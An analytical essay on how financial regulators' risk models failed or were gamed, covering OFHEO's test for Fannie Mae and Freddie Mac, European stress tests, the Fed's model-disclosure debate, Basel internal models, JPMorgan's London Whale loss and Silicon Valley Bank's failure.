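The companies could have gamed the test, because they knew every coefficient and knew that a loan without proof of income counted the same as one with it. Frame and colleagues argue that publishing the test in full turned it into a "compliance exercise" and would have allowed the companies to take risks that the model missed, but they do not show that the companies did so.

Their data weakly suggest that the companies did not buy uncounted risk on a large scale. If they had, the quality of their new loans should have dropped sharply. The credit score of a borrower at the tenth percentile fell from 650 in 1999 to 625 in 2007. Loans with little or no documentation made up about 10% of the companies' holdings in early 2005 and grew modestly after that. These changes are small compared with a fourfold error in defaults. However, the sample leaves out the rest of the companies'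 business and does not show whether a borrower had taken a second loan to cover the down payment.

Freddie Mac's hedging is also hard to interpret. OFHEO reported that hedges helped to lower the company's rising-rate requirement in early 2008, and by June that requirement was only $0.2 billion. The hedges may have protected the company against a real rise in rates, or it may have chosen them to suit the test's published rate path. Internal messages like those Valukas found at Lehman could settle the question, as could a comparison of the hedges the companies bought before and after the rule came out. Without either, rule-fitting is possible but unproven. The model's age and the gaps in the scenario are enough to explain the failure, so this is mainly a case of omission.

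The companies did have influence over their regulator. They spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounting, a provision in OFHEO's 2005 budget withheld money until the government replaced the agency's director. Frame and colleagues infer that OFHEO's staff were reluctant to change the rule in ways that might hurt the companies. This influence may have mattered more than any adjustment of the loans, because a company that can discourage updates to the model has less need to work around it.

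The accounting problem also affected the test. Fannie Mae's corrected accounts showed that its capital in 2003 was almost exactly equal to the risk-based requirement. FHFA's *Risk Based Capital* (2023), a table of past results, still lists a surplus of $13.4 billion for June 30, 2003, because OFHEO did not make the company resubmit its figures.

### Ireland and Dexia

Two European tests failed soon after supervisors had designed them, so age cannot explain their failure. In July 2010 the Committee of European Banking Supervisors published results for 91 banks. Seven failed, but Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland passed. That November, Ireland, which had guaranteed its banks' debts, needed an €85 billion rescue package.

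The 2010 scenario included a fall in the price of government bonds, but banks applied it only to bonds they held for trading. They kept most of their government bonds in a separate book, where the test assumed that every government would pay in full. The Irish banks were hurt instead by growing losses on property loans, and depositors and lenders withdrew money that autumn. The test measured banks' capital but not their ability to replace withdrawn funding.

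The European Banking Authority took over the stress tests in 2011 and tested 90 banks. Eight fell below its threshold, a core capital ratio of 5%. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian lender to local governments, had a ratio of 10.4% in the adverse scenario. By October its short-term lenders had pulled back, and Belgium, France and Luxembourg had to intervene. The 2011 scenario assumed that funding would become more expensive, but not that it would disappear. It also didn't include a default by any government. Europe's leaders were trying to convince investors that they could contain the Greek crisis, and supervisors would probably have found it awkward to publish a scenario that contradicted them.

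The authority did publish each bank's holdings of government bonds by country. An analyst who thought a Greek default likely could apply a loss to those holdings and recalculate the bank's capital. OFHEO had instead published its test's equations, but the companies did not release data on individual loans, so outsiders had little to put into the equations. Critics also had other worries, and before the crisis the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a proposal to make OFHEO's test measure interest-rate risk more accurately.

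### Whether the Federal Reserve should publish its models

The same argument has since come up at the Federal Reserve, which has tested the largest American banks regularly since a one-off exercise in 2009. Since 2020 the results have set part of each bank's capital requirement, called the stress capital buffer. The buffer equals the projected fall in the bank's capital ratio plus a year of planned dividends, with a floor of 2.5%. If the ratio falls by 3 percentage points in the test and dividends would use another 0.5, the bank must hold 3.5 points above its basic minimum. A change in a loss model can therefore raise a bank's required capital by billions of dollars.

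The Fed described its models publicly but did not release everything a bank would need to reproduce them. Bank trade associations sued in December 2024, arguing that the Fed should publish drafts of its models and scenarios for comment. In 2025 the Fed proposed to do that and to average each bank's results over two years.

The case for publication is partly about fairness, because a model that fixes a legal requirement works as a rule, and firms can normally read and contest a rule before it binds them. Publication can also make models more accurate. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said in a Federal Reserve release (2026) that feedback would let the Fed "correct any deficiencies in our supervisory models". Outsiders need published equations to find errors like the one that turned foreclosures into profits, and Frame and colleagues could diagnose OFHEO's model only because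 OFHEO had printed it.

Michael Barr, a Fed governor who had previously held Bowman's post, voted against the proposals. In a speech, *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025), he compared full disclosure to handing out the exam questions in advance and cited Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as a precedent. His best evidence of gaming is that some banks in the late 2010s bought short-term hedges that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the Fed's scenario. The hedges were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn, the banks could not have afforded to keep renewing them.

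This shows that banks will optimise against a stress test when they can. But they did it without the full models, because knowing the general shape of the scenario was enough, so secrecy makes gaming less precise but doesn't prevent it. Supervisors eventually dealt with the gaming.

Barr (2025) set out ten objections in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*. He warned that banks would move into assets whose risk the models understate, and that many might crowd into the same ones. Banks would object to models that overstate their losses and keep quiet about models that understate them, so each round of comments would push requirements down. They would also invest less in measuring risk themselves. He calculated that the proposed changes to three of the models would have raised projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 tests. According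 to the proposal, a change to the income model would largely offset this, but Barr doubted that the offset would last because the new model relied on the banks' own estimates.

The precedent he cites, OFHEO's test, is good evidence for his objection that a published model can become outdated, but much weaker evidence that firms exploit one. The Fed is also in a stronger position than OFHEO was because it writes a new scenario each year. In the 2026 scenario, house prices fall by about 30%, nearly three times the drop in OFHEO's. Whether the Fed's models stay current will depend on how quickly it can revise them once every material change needs public comment.

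As an alternative, Barr proposed separating the test from the capital requirement. The Fed would set the buffer by a fixed rule, high enough to make up the difference, and use the stress test to inform supervisors and investors. It could then keep its models private and change them at will. He conceded that capital requirements would fit each bank's risks less closely.

The Fed went ahead with publication. In February 2026 it froze the existing buffers until 2027 so that it could calculate new ones with models that had gone through public comment. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, dissented and called the freeze an early case of the stagnation he had predicted. In the June results from the Federal Reserve (2026), all 32 banks stayed above their minimums despite projected loan losses of more than $708 billion, but the results did not change any bank's requirement.

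The Fed's board adopted the final rules by 6 votes to 1 on September 30, 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed will invite comments every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models. According to the Brazilian news report *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* (TNOnline), the Fed will start averaging results in 2028 and expects yearly swings in requirements to shrink by about half, with no material effect on total capital. It will also test banks with large trading operations against two market shocks each year and count the worse one, which leaves those banks a little less certain what to prepare for. Barr opposed the final rules too, saying they would significantly weaken the test.

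## Banks' own risk models: Basel capital rules and JPMorgan's 2012 trading loss

OFHEO wrote the model used to assess Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but many of the world's largest banks write their own. Under international rules that took effect in Europe in 2007, a supervisor approves a bank's risk model, and the model's output helps determine how much capital the bank needs. A bank saves money when its own model produces a low estimate of risk.

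### From risk weight to required capital

The Basel Committee's basic formula is

required capital = exposure × risk weight × 8%

where exposure is the amount the bank has lent or could lose. The table shows, in millions, how much capital a bank needs for 100 of loans and how many loans 8 of capital can support.

| Risk weight | Capital for 100 of loans | Loans that 8 of capital supports |
|---|---|---|
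| 100% | 8.0 | 100 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 200 |
| 35% | 2.8 | 286 |
| 15% | 1.2 | 667 |

At a 35% risk weight, a 3% loss on the 286 of loans would be 8.6, enough to wipe out the bank's capital. Before the loss, the bank would report a capital ratio of 8%, the same as a bank with 100 of loans at full weight.

The first international agreement, Basel I (1988), fixed weights for broad classes of assets, such as 100% for company loans and 50% for most home mortgages. Plosser and Santos write in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* that the agreement was praised for harmonizing national rules but criticized for its simple weights. Basel II, published in 2004, let banks calculate the weights from their own estimates if their supervisor agreed. A bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year (PD), the share of the loan it would then lose (LGD), and the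 amount the borrower would owe at that point. In a more basic version for company loans, the bank estimates only the probability of default, and the rules set the other two values.

For a company loan, the rules turn these estimates into capital per dollar lent, K, as follows:

K = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD] × M

N converts a score on the bell curve into a probability, and G does the reverse. R measures how much borrowers tend to get into trouble at the same time, and M adjusts for the length of the loan. The rules set both R and M. Dividing K by 8% gives the risk weight.

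Suppose a company has a 1% chance of default. The term that starts with N is about 14%, which is the share of such companies that would default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. The formula subtracts the 1% that the bank should expect to default, leaving 13%. If the bank loses 45% of each defaulted loan, its unexpected loss is 5.9% of the portfolio. The adjustment for a two-and-a-half-year loan raises this to 7.4%, which gives a risk weight of 92%.

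The Basel Committee published the weights that its formula gives for other default probabilities on the same assumptions.

| Estimated probability of default | Risk weight | Capital for 100 million of loans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30% | 2.4 million |
| 0.5% | 70% | 5.6 million |
| 1.0% | 92% | 7.4 million |
| 1.5% | 106% | 8.4 million |

A bank that lowers its estimate of a company's yearly chance of default from 1% to 0.5% cuts the capital required for that loan by about a quarter. A supervisor would struggle to prove the lower estimate wrong from one year's results. A portfolio of 200 such companies should average two defaults a year at 1% and one at 0.5%, and chance could account for the difference.

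Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, shows how quickly a bank could use the saving. In June 2007 the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's bank supervisor, approved its risk models. Management later told a parliamentary committee that the risk weight on its home mortgages had fallen from 50% to 15%, which cut the capital required for £100 of mortgages from £4 to £1.20. In July the bank announced a 30% increase in its interim dividend. In September it could no longer renew its short-term funding, and depositors queued to withdraw their savings. A higher risk weight would not have prevented the run, since most borrowers were still paying, but it would have made it harder for the bank to claim weeks earlier that it had capital to spare.

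### Whether banks' estimates are too low

A bank with more defaults than its model predicted might just have had a bad year. To separate bad luck from bias, researchers need to compare its loans with others that were outstanding in the same year but were rated without the same incentive to underestimate risk. They could make this comparison in Germany, which introduced Basel II in 2007. Some banks adopted the model-based approach and moved their loans to it in stages, while others kept the traditional approach, in which capital requirements did not depend on the bank's own estimates.

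*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2014) compares the two approaches using loan-level data from the German central bank. Actual default rates on loans under the new approach were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks' estimates. With the risk weights above, estimating a 0.5% default rate for companies that actually default at 1.5% would reduce required capital by about a third. Loans under the new approach also had higher default and loss rates than loans under the traditional one, yet their risk weights were significantly lower.

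The 2008 crisis can explain at most part of the models' prediction error. It began soon after the reform, and any model built on calmer years would have predicted too few defaults. But an earlier version of the study, *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, found no such error for loans that remained under the traditional approach, even though they went through the same recession. The banks chose which loans to move first, though, so the two groups may have differed in ways the data do not capture.

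The interest rates make an honest mistake less likely. *The limits of model-based regulation* reports that banks charged higher rates on loans made under the new approach. A bank that believed these borrowers were safer would normally have charged them less, especially since the loans required less capital. The loan officers who set the rates apparently knew something that the capital models left out.

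The reform favoured large banks. Behn and colleagues found that large banks' capital charges fell and that these banks expanded their lending at the expense of smaller banks outside the new approach. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Behn and colleagues conclude that total credit risk in the financial system increased, although the reform aimed to reduce it, and recommend simpler rules.

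In the United States, several banks often share one large loan, called a syndicated loan, and each must estimate the same borrower's risk. If one bank's estimates are consistently lower than the others', the difference cannot come from the borrowers. In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2018) found that banks with less capital reported lower risk. The pattern was stronger for large, risky and opaque borrowers, where a low estimate saves more capital or is harder to challenge. It also held when they compared each bank with itself at different levels of capital, so it is not just that some banks are always optimistic. In the working paper, banks' average default estimates differed by up to one percentage point.

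Comparing banks' estimates cannot show which is correct, because a cautious bank might overstate risk. But estimates from banks with little capital also explained less of the variation in loan prices than estimates from better-capitalized banks, which suggests that the weaker banks' estimates contained less information about the borrower. Together with the German default data, this is good evidence that some banks understated risk to save capital, though it does not give a reliable figure for banks worldwide.

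### Trading risk

Banks' main internal estimate of risk for the securities and derivatives they trade has been value at risk, or VaR. A one-day VaR of $100 million at 99% means that the bank expects to lose more than $100 million on one trading day in a hundred. VaR does not measure how much more, so two banks can have the same VaR even if one loses $101 million on its worst day of the year and the other loses $2 billion.

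Supervisors can at least check how often a bank's losses exceed its VaR. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, a set of slides by Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, explains that the capital charge equals VaR times a multiplier, which depends on the number of these "exceptions" in the past year. An accurate model should have two or three a year. Under the Basel scale, the multiplier stays at 3 for up to four exceptions, rises to 3.4 at the fifth and reaches 4 at the tenth.

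This penalty can offset the benefit of understating VaR. If a bank reports a VaR 20% below the true one and its daily results follow a bell curve, it will have about eight exceptions a year, which raises the multiplier to 3.75. Since 3.75 × 0.8 = 3, it ends up needing as much capital as a bank that reports its VaR accurately. But the lower VaR reduces required capital at once, while the multiplier rises only after the exceptions occur. A bank short of capital this quarter may accept that trade, and in quiet markets it may never have the exceptions.

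Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, found that banks had substantially more exceptions in the quarter after their equity fell. In a first draft, Begley and colleagues (2014) reported three times as many exceptions after a one-standard-deviation fall in equity. Under-reporting was also more frequent at banks with larger trading operations.

Market turmoil could be an innocent explanation, since it reduces a bank's equity and also makes its model, which is built on past prices, out of date. To test whether incentives mattered too, the study used a point in the Basel rules where the expected benefit of under-reporting changes abruptly, and found further support for a causal link between incentives and under-reporting. Banks also have considerable freedom to choose how they simulate losses and how much price history they use, so they can lower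 their VaR without entering a false number. Less-capitalized banks tend to choose less conservative methods.

Banks under-reported risk especially often when the whole financial system was under stress. The World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015) therefore concludes that banks' own risk measures are least informative during such periods, when accuracy matters most.

### JPMorgan's synthetic credit portfolio

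Statistical studies can show that banks report lower risk when they have a motive to, but they rarely show who changed a model or why. Much more detailed records exist for JPMorgan Chase's loss of at least $6.2 billion on a single portfolio of derivatives in 2012. The bank released a review by its own management task force in January 2013, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published its findings that March as *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*.

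JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. From London it also ran the synthetic credit portfolio, which held credit default swaps. These contracts work like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if the company defaults. JPMorgan described the portfolio as a hedge that would make money if a recession hurt the bank's borrowers. The portfolio's net size, measured by the debt that the contracts covered, grew from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011.

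At the end of 2011, management told the CIO to reduce its risk-weighted assets before stricter Basel rules took effect. The traders estimated that selling about a third of the portfolio would cost more than $500 million. They kept most of the old contracts and bought new ones that would gain when the old ones lost, so that the two sides would largely cancel out in the risk calculations. By the end of March 2012 the portfolio had tripled to $157 billion, partly because the traders were trying to reduce its risk-weighted assets.

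The two sides did not cancel out in practice because they covered different companies over different periods, and the bank lost money on both as prices moved. The positions were also so large that JPMorgan could not sell them quickly without moving the market against itself. Other traders noticed and nicknamed Bruno Iksil, who did much of the buying, the London Whale.

### A new model halves the VaR

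The CIO had a VaR limit of $95 million, at a 95% confidence level, and the whole bank had a limit of $125 million. In January 2012 the portfolio pushed VaR over both limits for four days in a row. The bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and its chief risk officer approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit to $140 million. On January 27, the CIO adopted a new VaR model, which cut its VaR from $132 million to $66 million overnight and ended the breach.

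JPMorgan's task force gave some innocent reasons for the change. Work on the new model had begun in 2011 because staff thought the old one overstated the portfolio's risk and because new Basel requirements were coming. But the task force also found that CIO staff had pressed the bank's model reviewers to finish quickly because of the breach, and that the reviewers may have overlooked flaws as a result. The model's developer worked for the traders' side of the business and had never built a VaR model before.

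The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied data between them by hand. One formula was meant to measure the change in a rate relative to its average, but it divided by the sum of the old and new rates:

intended: (new − old) / ((new + old) / 2)

actual: (new − old) / (new + old)

If a rate rose from 1.0% to 1.2%, the correct result was 0.2/1.1, or about 18%. The spreadsheet gave 0.2/2.2, or about 9%. The error halved every such change and so made prices look half as volatile. The task force thought the error had probably contributed to the fall in VaR but could not tell by how much, partly because it did not know whether every calculation contained the error.

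On April 13 JPMorgan told investors that the CIO's average VaR in the first quarter had been $67 million, without mentioning that it had changed the model used to calculate it. On May 10, after returning to the old model, it put the first-quarter average at $129 million. JPMorgan had changed its model when the old one showed a breach, and Silicon Valley Bank did the same with its interest-rate risk model ten years later.

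### Limits that did not limit

VaR was only one of the measures that JPMorgan calculated, and several others continued to show the problem.

| Measure | What it showed in early 2012 | Response |
|---|---|---|
| VaR | CIO at $132 million against a limit of $95 million | Higher bank-wide limit, then a new model |
| Sensitivity to small changes in credit prices | More than 1,000% above the limit by mid-April | Risk staff considered the limit outdated and let trading continue |
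| Comprehensive risk measure, an estimate of the worst loss in a year at 99.9% | $6.3 billion, about three times the earlier figure | A senior CIO risk manager said the numbers looked "like garbage" |

According to the Senate subcommittee, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. Managers, risk staff and traders received reports of the breaches but usually ignored them or raised the limit.

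One of the bank's internal models produced an estimate of $6.3 billion more than two months before the public heard of a loss. The estimate was very close to the final loss, though partly by coincidence, because the portfolio kept changing after the calculation. Staff doubted the figure because it had tripled, and a CIO modeller discussed how to lower it in an e-mail headed "Optimizing regulatory capital". Staff accepted another change, which cut the bank's VaR in half, and used the new number.

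The reported losses were too small as well. Dealers quote a price at which they will buy a contract and a higher price at which they will sell it, and the CIO had normally valued its holdings near the midpoint. In late January, the traders began choosing prices at the more favourable end of the range. By March 16 they had reported losses of $161 million for the year, but at midpoint prices the total would have been $593 million. The bank's price checkers accepted values within the dealers' range, and in May an internal review concluded that the valuations complied with accounting principles.

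That conclusion lasted until July, two months later, when JPMorgan reviewed recorded calls and messages and said it was no longer confident that the traders had chosen the prices in good faith. It lowered its first-quarter income by $459 million after tax. The SEC's later order also cites JPMorgan's quarterly report of May 10, which stated that the bank's disclosure controls were effective. That same day, the bank announced a loss of about $2 billion since the start of April.

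### What the examiners saw

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency, supervised JPMorgan's main bank and had about 65 examiners working inside it. The Senate subcommittee found that the CIO's routine reports to the OCC left out the portfolio's results in early 2012, as its losses were growing. When press stories about the "Whale" appeared in April, the bank told the examiners that the trades were a hedge, and the examiners soon considered the matter closed. They did not learn how serious the losses were until early May.

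The bank withheld important figures, but the documents it did provide gave examiners several reasons to ask for them. The examiners received reports of risk-limit breaches but did not follow up. They did not notice when some regular CIO reports stopped arriving, and they did not question the new VaR model even though it was expected to reduce VaR dramatically.

On April 13, Dimon told investors on a call that the press coverage was "a complete tempest in a teapot". JPMorgan later acknowledged serious mistakes but denied that its senior managers had meant to mislead anyone. Ina Drew, who ran the CIO, said that members of her London team had hidden the true value of the positions from her. Prosecutors charged two of those traders, Javier Martin-Artajo and Julien Grout, with fraud, which both denied. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2017 because they no longer thought they could rely on their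 main witness, Iksil, who said he had warned his superiors about the portfolio.

JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) called the Chief Investment Office's judgement, execution and escalation of problems in the first quarter "poor", and found that scrutiny had not kept up with the portfolio's complexity. The final report was gentler on the chief executive, saying that Dimon "could have better tested his reliance on what he was told". Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, called the review an "inside job" and pointed out that the task force's views on Dimon matched the conclusions he had reached about himself.

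That is a fair objection to the report's verdict on Dimon, since his subordinates wrote it, but it has less force against the technical findings. The bank had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing spreadsheet error. It also said in its filing for 2012 that many of the changes in the JPMorgan Chase reviews matched those that the Federal Reserve and the OCC required in January 2013. In September 2013 the bank agreed to pay $920 million to American and British authorities.

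The loss never endangered JPMorgan, which still made a profit of $21.3 billion in 2012. The case combines all three ways a report can mislead. VaR did not measure how large extreme losses could be, and the bank took the new positions partly to fit the rules. Prosecutors alleged fraud in the valuations but never proved it.

### Why regulators kept internal models

Fixed weights also encourage banks to hold riskier loans. If every company loan has a weight of 100%, a bank needs the same capital to lend to a safe company at 4% interest as to a weak one at 9%. The loan to the weak company earns more per dollar of capital, at least until borrowers default. Under Basel I, banks shifted towards such loans and sold or securitized safe loans whose weights were too high for their risk. A weight that rises with risk reduces this incentive, provided the risk is estimated honestly.

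Defenders of internal models add that banks know their borrowers better than any rule-maker, and that the approach forces them to collect years of data on defaults. Differences between banks' risk weights do not by themselves prove manipulation. In 2013 the Basel Committee attributed up to three quarters of the variation in credit-risk weights to real differences in the banks' assets. When it then asked banks to assess the same hypothetical portfolio, most of the results were fairly close, but the outliers would have moved a 10% capital ratio up or down by as much as two percentage points.

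That is a large error for a figure that regulators use to judge whether a bank is sound. The Basel Committee therefore kept internal models but limited how much they could reduce required capital, mainly through an output floor and a leverage ratio.

The Basel Committee adopted the output floor in December 2017. It requires a bank that uses its own models to report total risk-weighted assets of at least 72.5% of the total under the standard weights. Suppose the 100 million of loans from the earlier example were the bank's only assets and had a standard weight of 100% and a modelled weight of 35%. The floor would raise the weight to 72.5% and the required capital from 2.8 million to 5.8 million. Capital of 8 million would then support about 138 million of loans instead of 286 million.

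The leverage ratio ignores risk weights. Basel requires capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposures, including some off its balance sheet, so 8 million of capital can support at most 267 million of loans. This adds little to the floor in the example, but it can matter more for mortgages. Northern Rock's 15% weight implied capital of 1.2% of its mortgages, less than half the 3% that the leverage ratio would have required.

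The leverage ratio has the same weakness as fixed weights, but to a greater degree. When it determines how much capital a bank needs, a government bond requires as much capital as a risky loan, so the bank has a reason to replace the bond with the loan. The output floor is less crude, but a bank whose modelled requirement falls below the floor gains nothing from a more accurate model. Both rules work best as backstops that most banks do not reach most of the time. They reduce the reward for a low risk estimate, but they do not make the estimate correct.

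The Basel Committee also changed the models themselves, setting a minimum default probability of 0.05% for company loans and stopping banks from estimating their own loss rates on loans to large companies. For trading, it replaced VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days, which reflects the size of extreme losses. These changes do not govern the internal limits that JPMorgan's managers raised or ignored.

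### The backstops in 2026

The European Union began applying the output floor in 2025, at 50%. The floor is 55% in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030, with some temporary relief after that. Britain plans to start in January 2027.

The United States has a stricter version, in effect a floor of 100%. Under a 2010 law, its largest banks calculate their capital with both the standard weights and their own models and must meet the higher requirement. But American regulators have relaxed the leverage ratio. The largest banking groups used to need an extra two percentage points above the 3% minimum. Since April 2026 the extra has been half of each group's surcharge for systemic importance, which for most of them is less than two points. Regulators argued that the old ratio discouraged banks from holding and trading government bonds, the distortion that critics of unweighted ratios had predicted.

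On March 19, 2026, the federal agencies also proposed a wider package of changes to capital requirements for banks of all sizes, according to a commentary by the law firm Simpson Thacher on a Columbia Law School blog.

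## Silicon Valley Bank: disclosed bond losses and a clean audit opinion

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) lost money on US government bonds and government-backed mortgage securities, which carry some of the lowest risk weights because they almost never default. Few outsiders could value the derivatives on which JPMorgan lost billions, but anyone could read the size of SVB's loss in the annual report the bank published on February 24, 2023, two weeks before it failed.

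Deposits from SVB's start-up customers grew rapidly while venture capital was plentiful. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) reports that the bank's total assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021. SVB put much of the new money into long-term bonds when interest rates were very low.

### Why the bonds lost value

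A bond pays fixed interest every year and repays its face value at the end. Its price is what a buyer would pay today for those future payments:

price = c/(1 + y) + c/(1 + y)² + … + (c + 100)/(1 + y)ⁿ

where c is the yearly interest on $100 of face value, n is the number of years left, and y is the yield that buyers can get on similar new bonds. When y rises, each future payment is worth less today, and payments far in the future lose the most. The table gives the price of a bond that pays 1.5% a year.

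| Years left | Price when new bonds yield 1.5% | Price when new bonds yield 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 95.3 |
| 5 | 100 | 88.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 79.7 |

The Federal Reserve raised its policy rate from 0.25% in March 2022 to 4.5% that December. About 65% of the bonds in SVB's largest portfolio would not mature for more than five years.

How a bank classifies a bond determines whether such a loss appears on its balance sheet. The bank carries available-for-sale bonds at market price and held-to-maturity bonds at amortized cost, which is the purchase price adjusted gradually towards the face value. If it sells some held-to-maturity bonds early, it generally has to carry the rest at market price.

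SVB held $91.3 billion of held-to-maturity bonds at the end of 2022. The table compares the figures SVB reported with those it would have reported at market prices, in billions of dollars.

| | As reported | Held-to-maturity bonds at market price |
|---|---|---|
| Held-to-maturity bonds | 91.3 | 76.2 |
| Total assets | 211.8 | 196.7 |
| Equity | 15.5 | 0.4 |

The last figure is rough because it combines the group's bond loss with the equity of its main bank, and ignores tax relief on the loss and the value of cheap deposits when interest rates were high. Even with generous allowances for the tax relief and deposits, SVB had lost much of the cushion that its capital ratio was supposed to measure.

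### How the loss became real

Jack Pohlman, who led KPMG's audit of SVB, told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that the $15 billion loss "would reverse itself" as the bonds approached maturity. He was right about the bonds, which the government was almost certain to repay in full. But a bank that holds a 1.5% bond while rates are at 4% still bears the loss through years of low income. It can afford to hold the bond to maturity only if its own funding stays cheap. If SVB had needed to fund the whole portfolio at 4.5%, it would have lost roughly $2.7 billion a year on bonds paying 1.5%.

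SVB's deposits fell from more than $200 billion in March 2022 to about $166 billion a year later. Investors had put about 35% less money into start-ups worldwide in 2022 than in 2021, and SVB's start-up customers were spending their deposits. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold almost all its available-for-sale bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2 billion of capital.

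If the bank needed more cash, its next source was the held-to-maturity bonds, and selling some of them would have brought the whole $15 billion loss into its accounts. It could also borrow against them, but lenders look at the market value of collateral. SVB was still preparing one such deal on the afternoon of March 9.

Federal insurance covers deposits up to $250,000, and about 94% of SVB's deposits by value were above that limit. Customers asked to withdraw $42 billion on March 9, a quarter of all deposits and almost three times the bank's equity. Requests for another $100 billion were waiting the next morning, when California's regulator closed the bank. In May 2023 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation estimated its loss at $16.1 billion.

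### The bank's own measure

Banks usually measure interest-rate risk in two ways. They project interest income over the next year or so, and they calculate how a change in rates would affect the economic value of equity (EVE), which is the present value of everything the bank expects to receive minus the present value of everything it expects to pay. The trade article *Hear no EVE, see no EVE* reports that most American banks disclose only the effect on earnings. That can make rising rates look like good news, because floating-rate borrowers pay more at once, while depositors may not ask for higher rates until later.

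EVE depends heavily on how long the bank assumes depositors will stay. Suppose the small bank's 40 of bonds lose 6% of their value for each percentage point that rates rise, its loans adjust to market rates, and it pays nothing on its 80 of deposits. If rates rise two points, the bonds lose 4.8. But the free deposits become more valuable to the bank, by about 2% of their amount for each year they stay. If the bank assumes they will stay for one year, they gain 1.6 and EVE falls by 3.2, which is 40% of the bank's equity. If it assumes three years, they gain 4.8 and EVE does not fall, although the loss on the bonds is the same.

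By the last quarter of 2021, an internal report showed that SVB had breached its own limit for this risk, according to *Additional Topics*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's review of the failure. In April 2022 the bank changed its model to assume that deposits would stay longer. The Fed found that SVB changed its assumptions to make its measured risks smaller, according to Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). The bank also removed its hedges as rates started to rise.

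The new assumption kept EVE within the limit only briefly. In December 2022 an executive told directors that the bank had been in breach for six months and probably could not fix the problem by the end of the year. SVB had usually published its EVE results in its annual report. The draft for 2022 showed a loss to equity of $4.7 billion that grew as rates rose, but the bank deleted the analysis in the weeks before publication.

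KPMG received a draft with the deletion marked, and the Senate staff found no sign that anyone at the firm asked about it. Auditors read the parts of an annual report outside the accounts mainly to check for contradictions with the accounts, so KPMG may have had no duty to object. But the deletion left readers without the only published figure designed to show how a further rise in rates would affect the bank's value.

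### What the examiners did

The Federal Reserve (2023) published its review of the failure that April. Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, wrote in the cover letter that the failure was "a textbook case of mismanagement" and that the Fed's supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. Fed staff who had not supervised SVB directly wrote the review in under seven weeks, and the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges that they had the benefit of hindsight. Five months later, the inspector general's report also criticized the supervision.

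The Washington Examiner's *‘Unflinching’ Fed panel report reveals causes of Silicon Valley Bank’s downfall* quotes the Fed as saying that SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Yet according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, supervisors rated SVB's management satisfactory and its liquidity strong from 2017 through 2021. They did not lower its overall rating until August 2022.

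Much of the criticism concerned process. In May 2022 the Fed told SVB to improve its board's effectiveness, its risk-management program and its internal audit department, which the Fed said did not challenge management enough. A bank can respond to such findings with new policies, committees and staff without selling any bonds. In September 2022 an executive told SVB's directors that work to improve the risk division was behind schedule and that about 40% of the division's controls were failing tests.

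The Fed also had the financial figures. In June 2022, an internal Fed report on unrealized bond losses listed SVB among the banks with the largest losses relative to capital. Every bank with a higher ratio was smaller than SVB. The inspector general concluded that examiners should have looked much more closely at how rising rates affected the held-to-maturity bonds. He also found that supervisors of large banks tended to focus on risk management and its processes.

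On August 17, 2022, the Fed told SVB that it intended to take formal enforcement action, but the action had not begun when the bank failed almost seven months later. The inspector general also blamed staff shortages, a lack of large-bank experience, a pause in examinations during the pandemic and a poor handover when SVB moved to the team for larger banks. Barr's review gave more weight to the lighter supervision the Fed adopted after a 2018 law eased the rules for midsize banks.

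### KPMG's audit plan

KPMG presented its plan for the 2022 audit to SVB's directors on April 22, 2022, soon after rates began to rise. The plan listed risks of error and fraud in the accounting for loan losses but did not mention interest rates or the bank's risk management. Three days before the presentation, Fed examiners had told the auditors that SVB's problems showed "foundational weaknesses". In January 2023, KPMG gave the directors a list of ten regulatory challenges for the year, which included climate and cryptocurrency payments but not further rate rises.

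KPMG reviewed the Fed's criticisms in August 2022 and decided that they did not affect its audit. It reached the same conclusion about all 170 reports it had received from SVB's internal auditors, some of which described risk models that lacked key information. KPMG explained that the internal audit department did not examine controls over financial reporting, for which KPMG relied on a different department.

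The clean audit opinion is defensible for an audit that looks for misstatements. KPMG tested the market value of the bonds, and nobody has shown that the published figure was wrong. But the bank could carry the bonds at cost only if it could hold them to maturity, which depended on keeping its deposits. Its poor liquidity management was therefore relevant to the accounting too.

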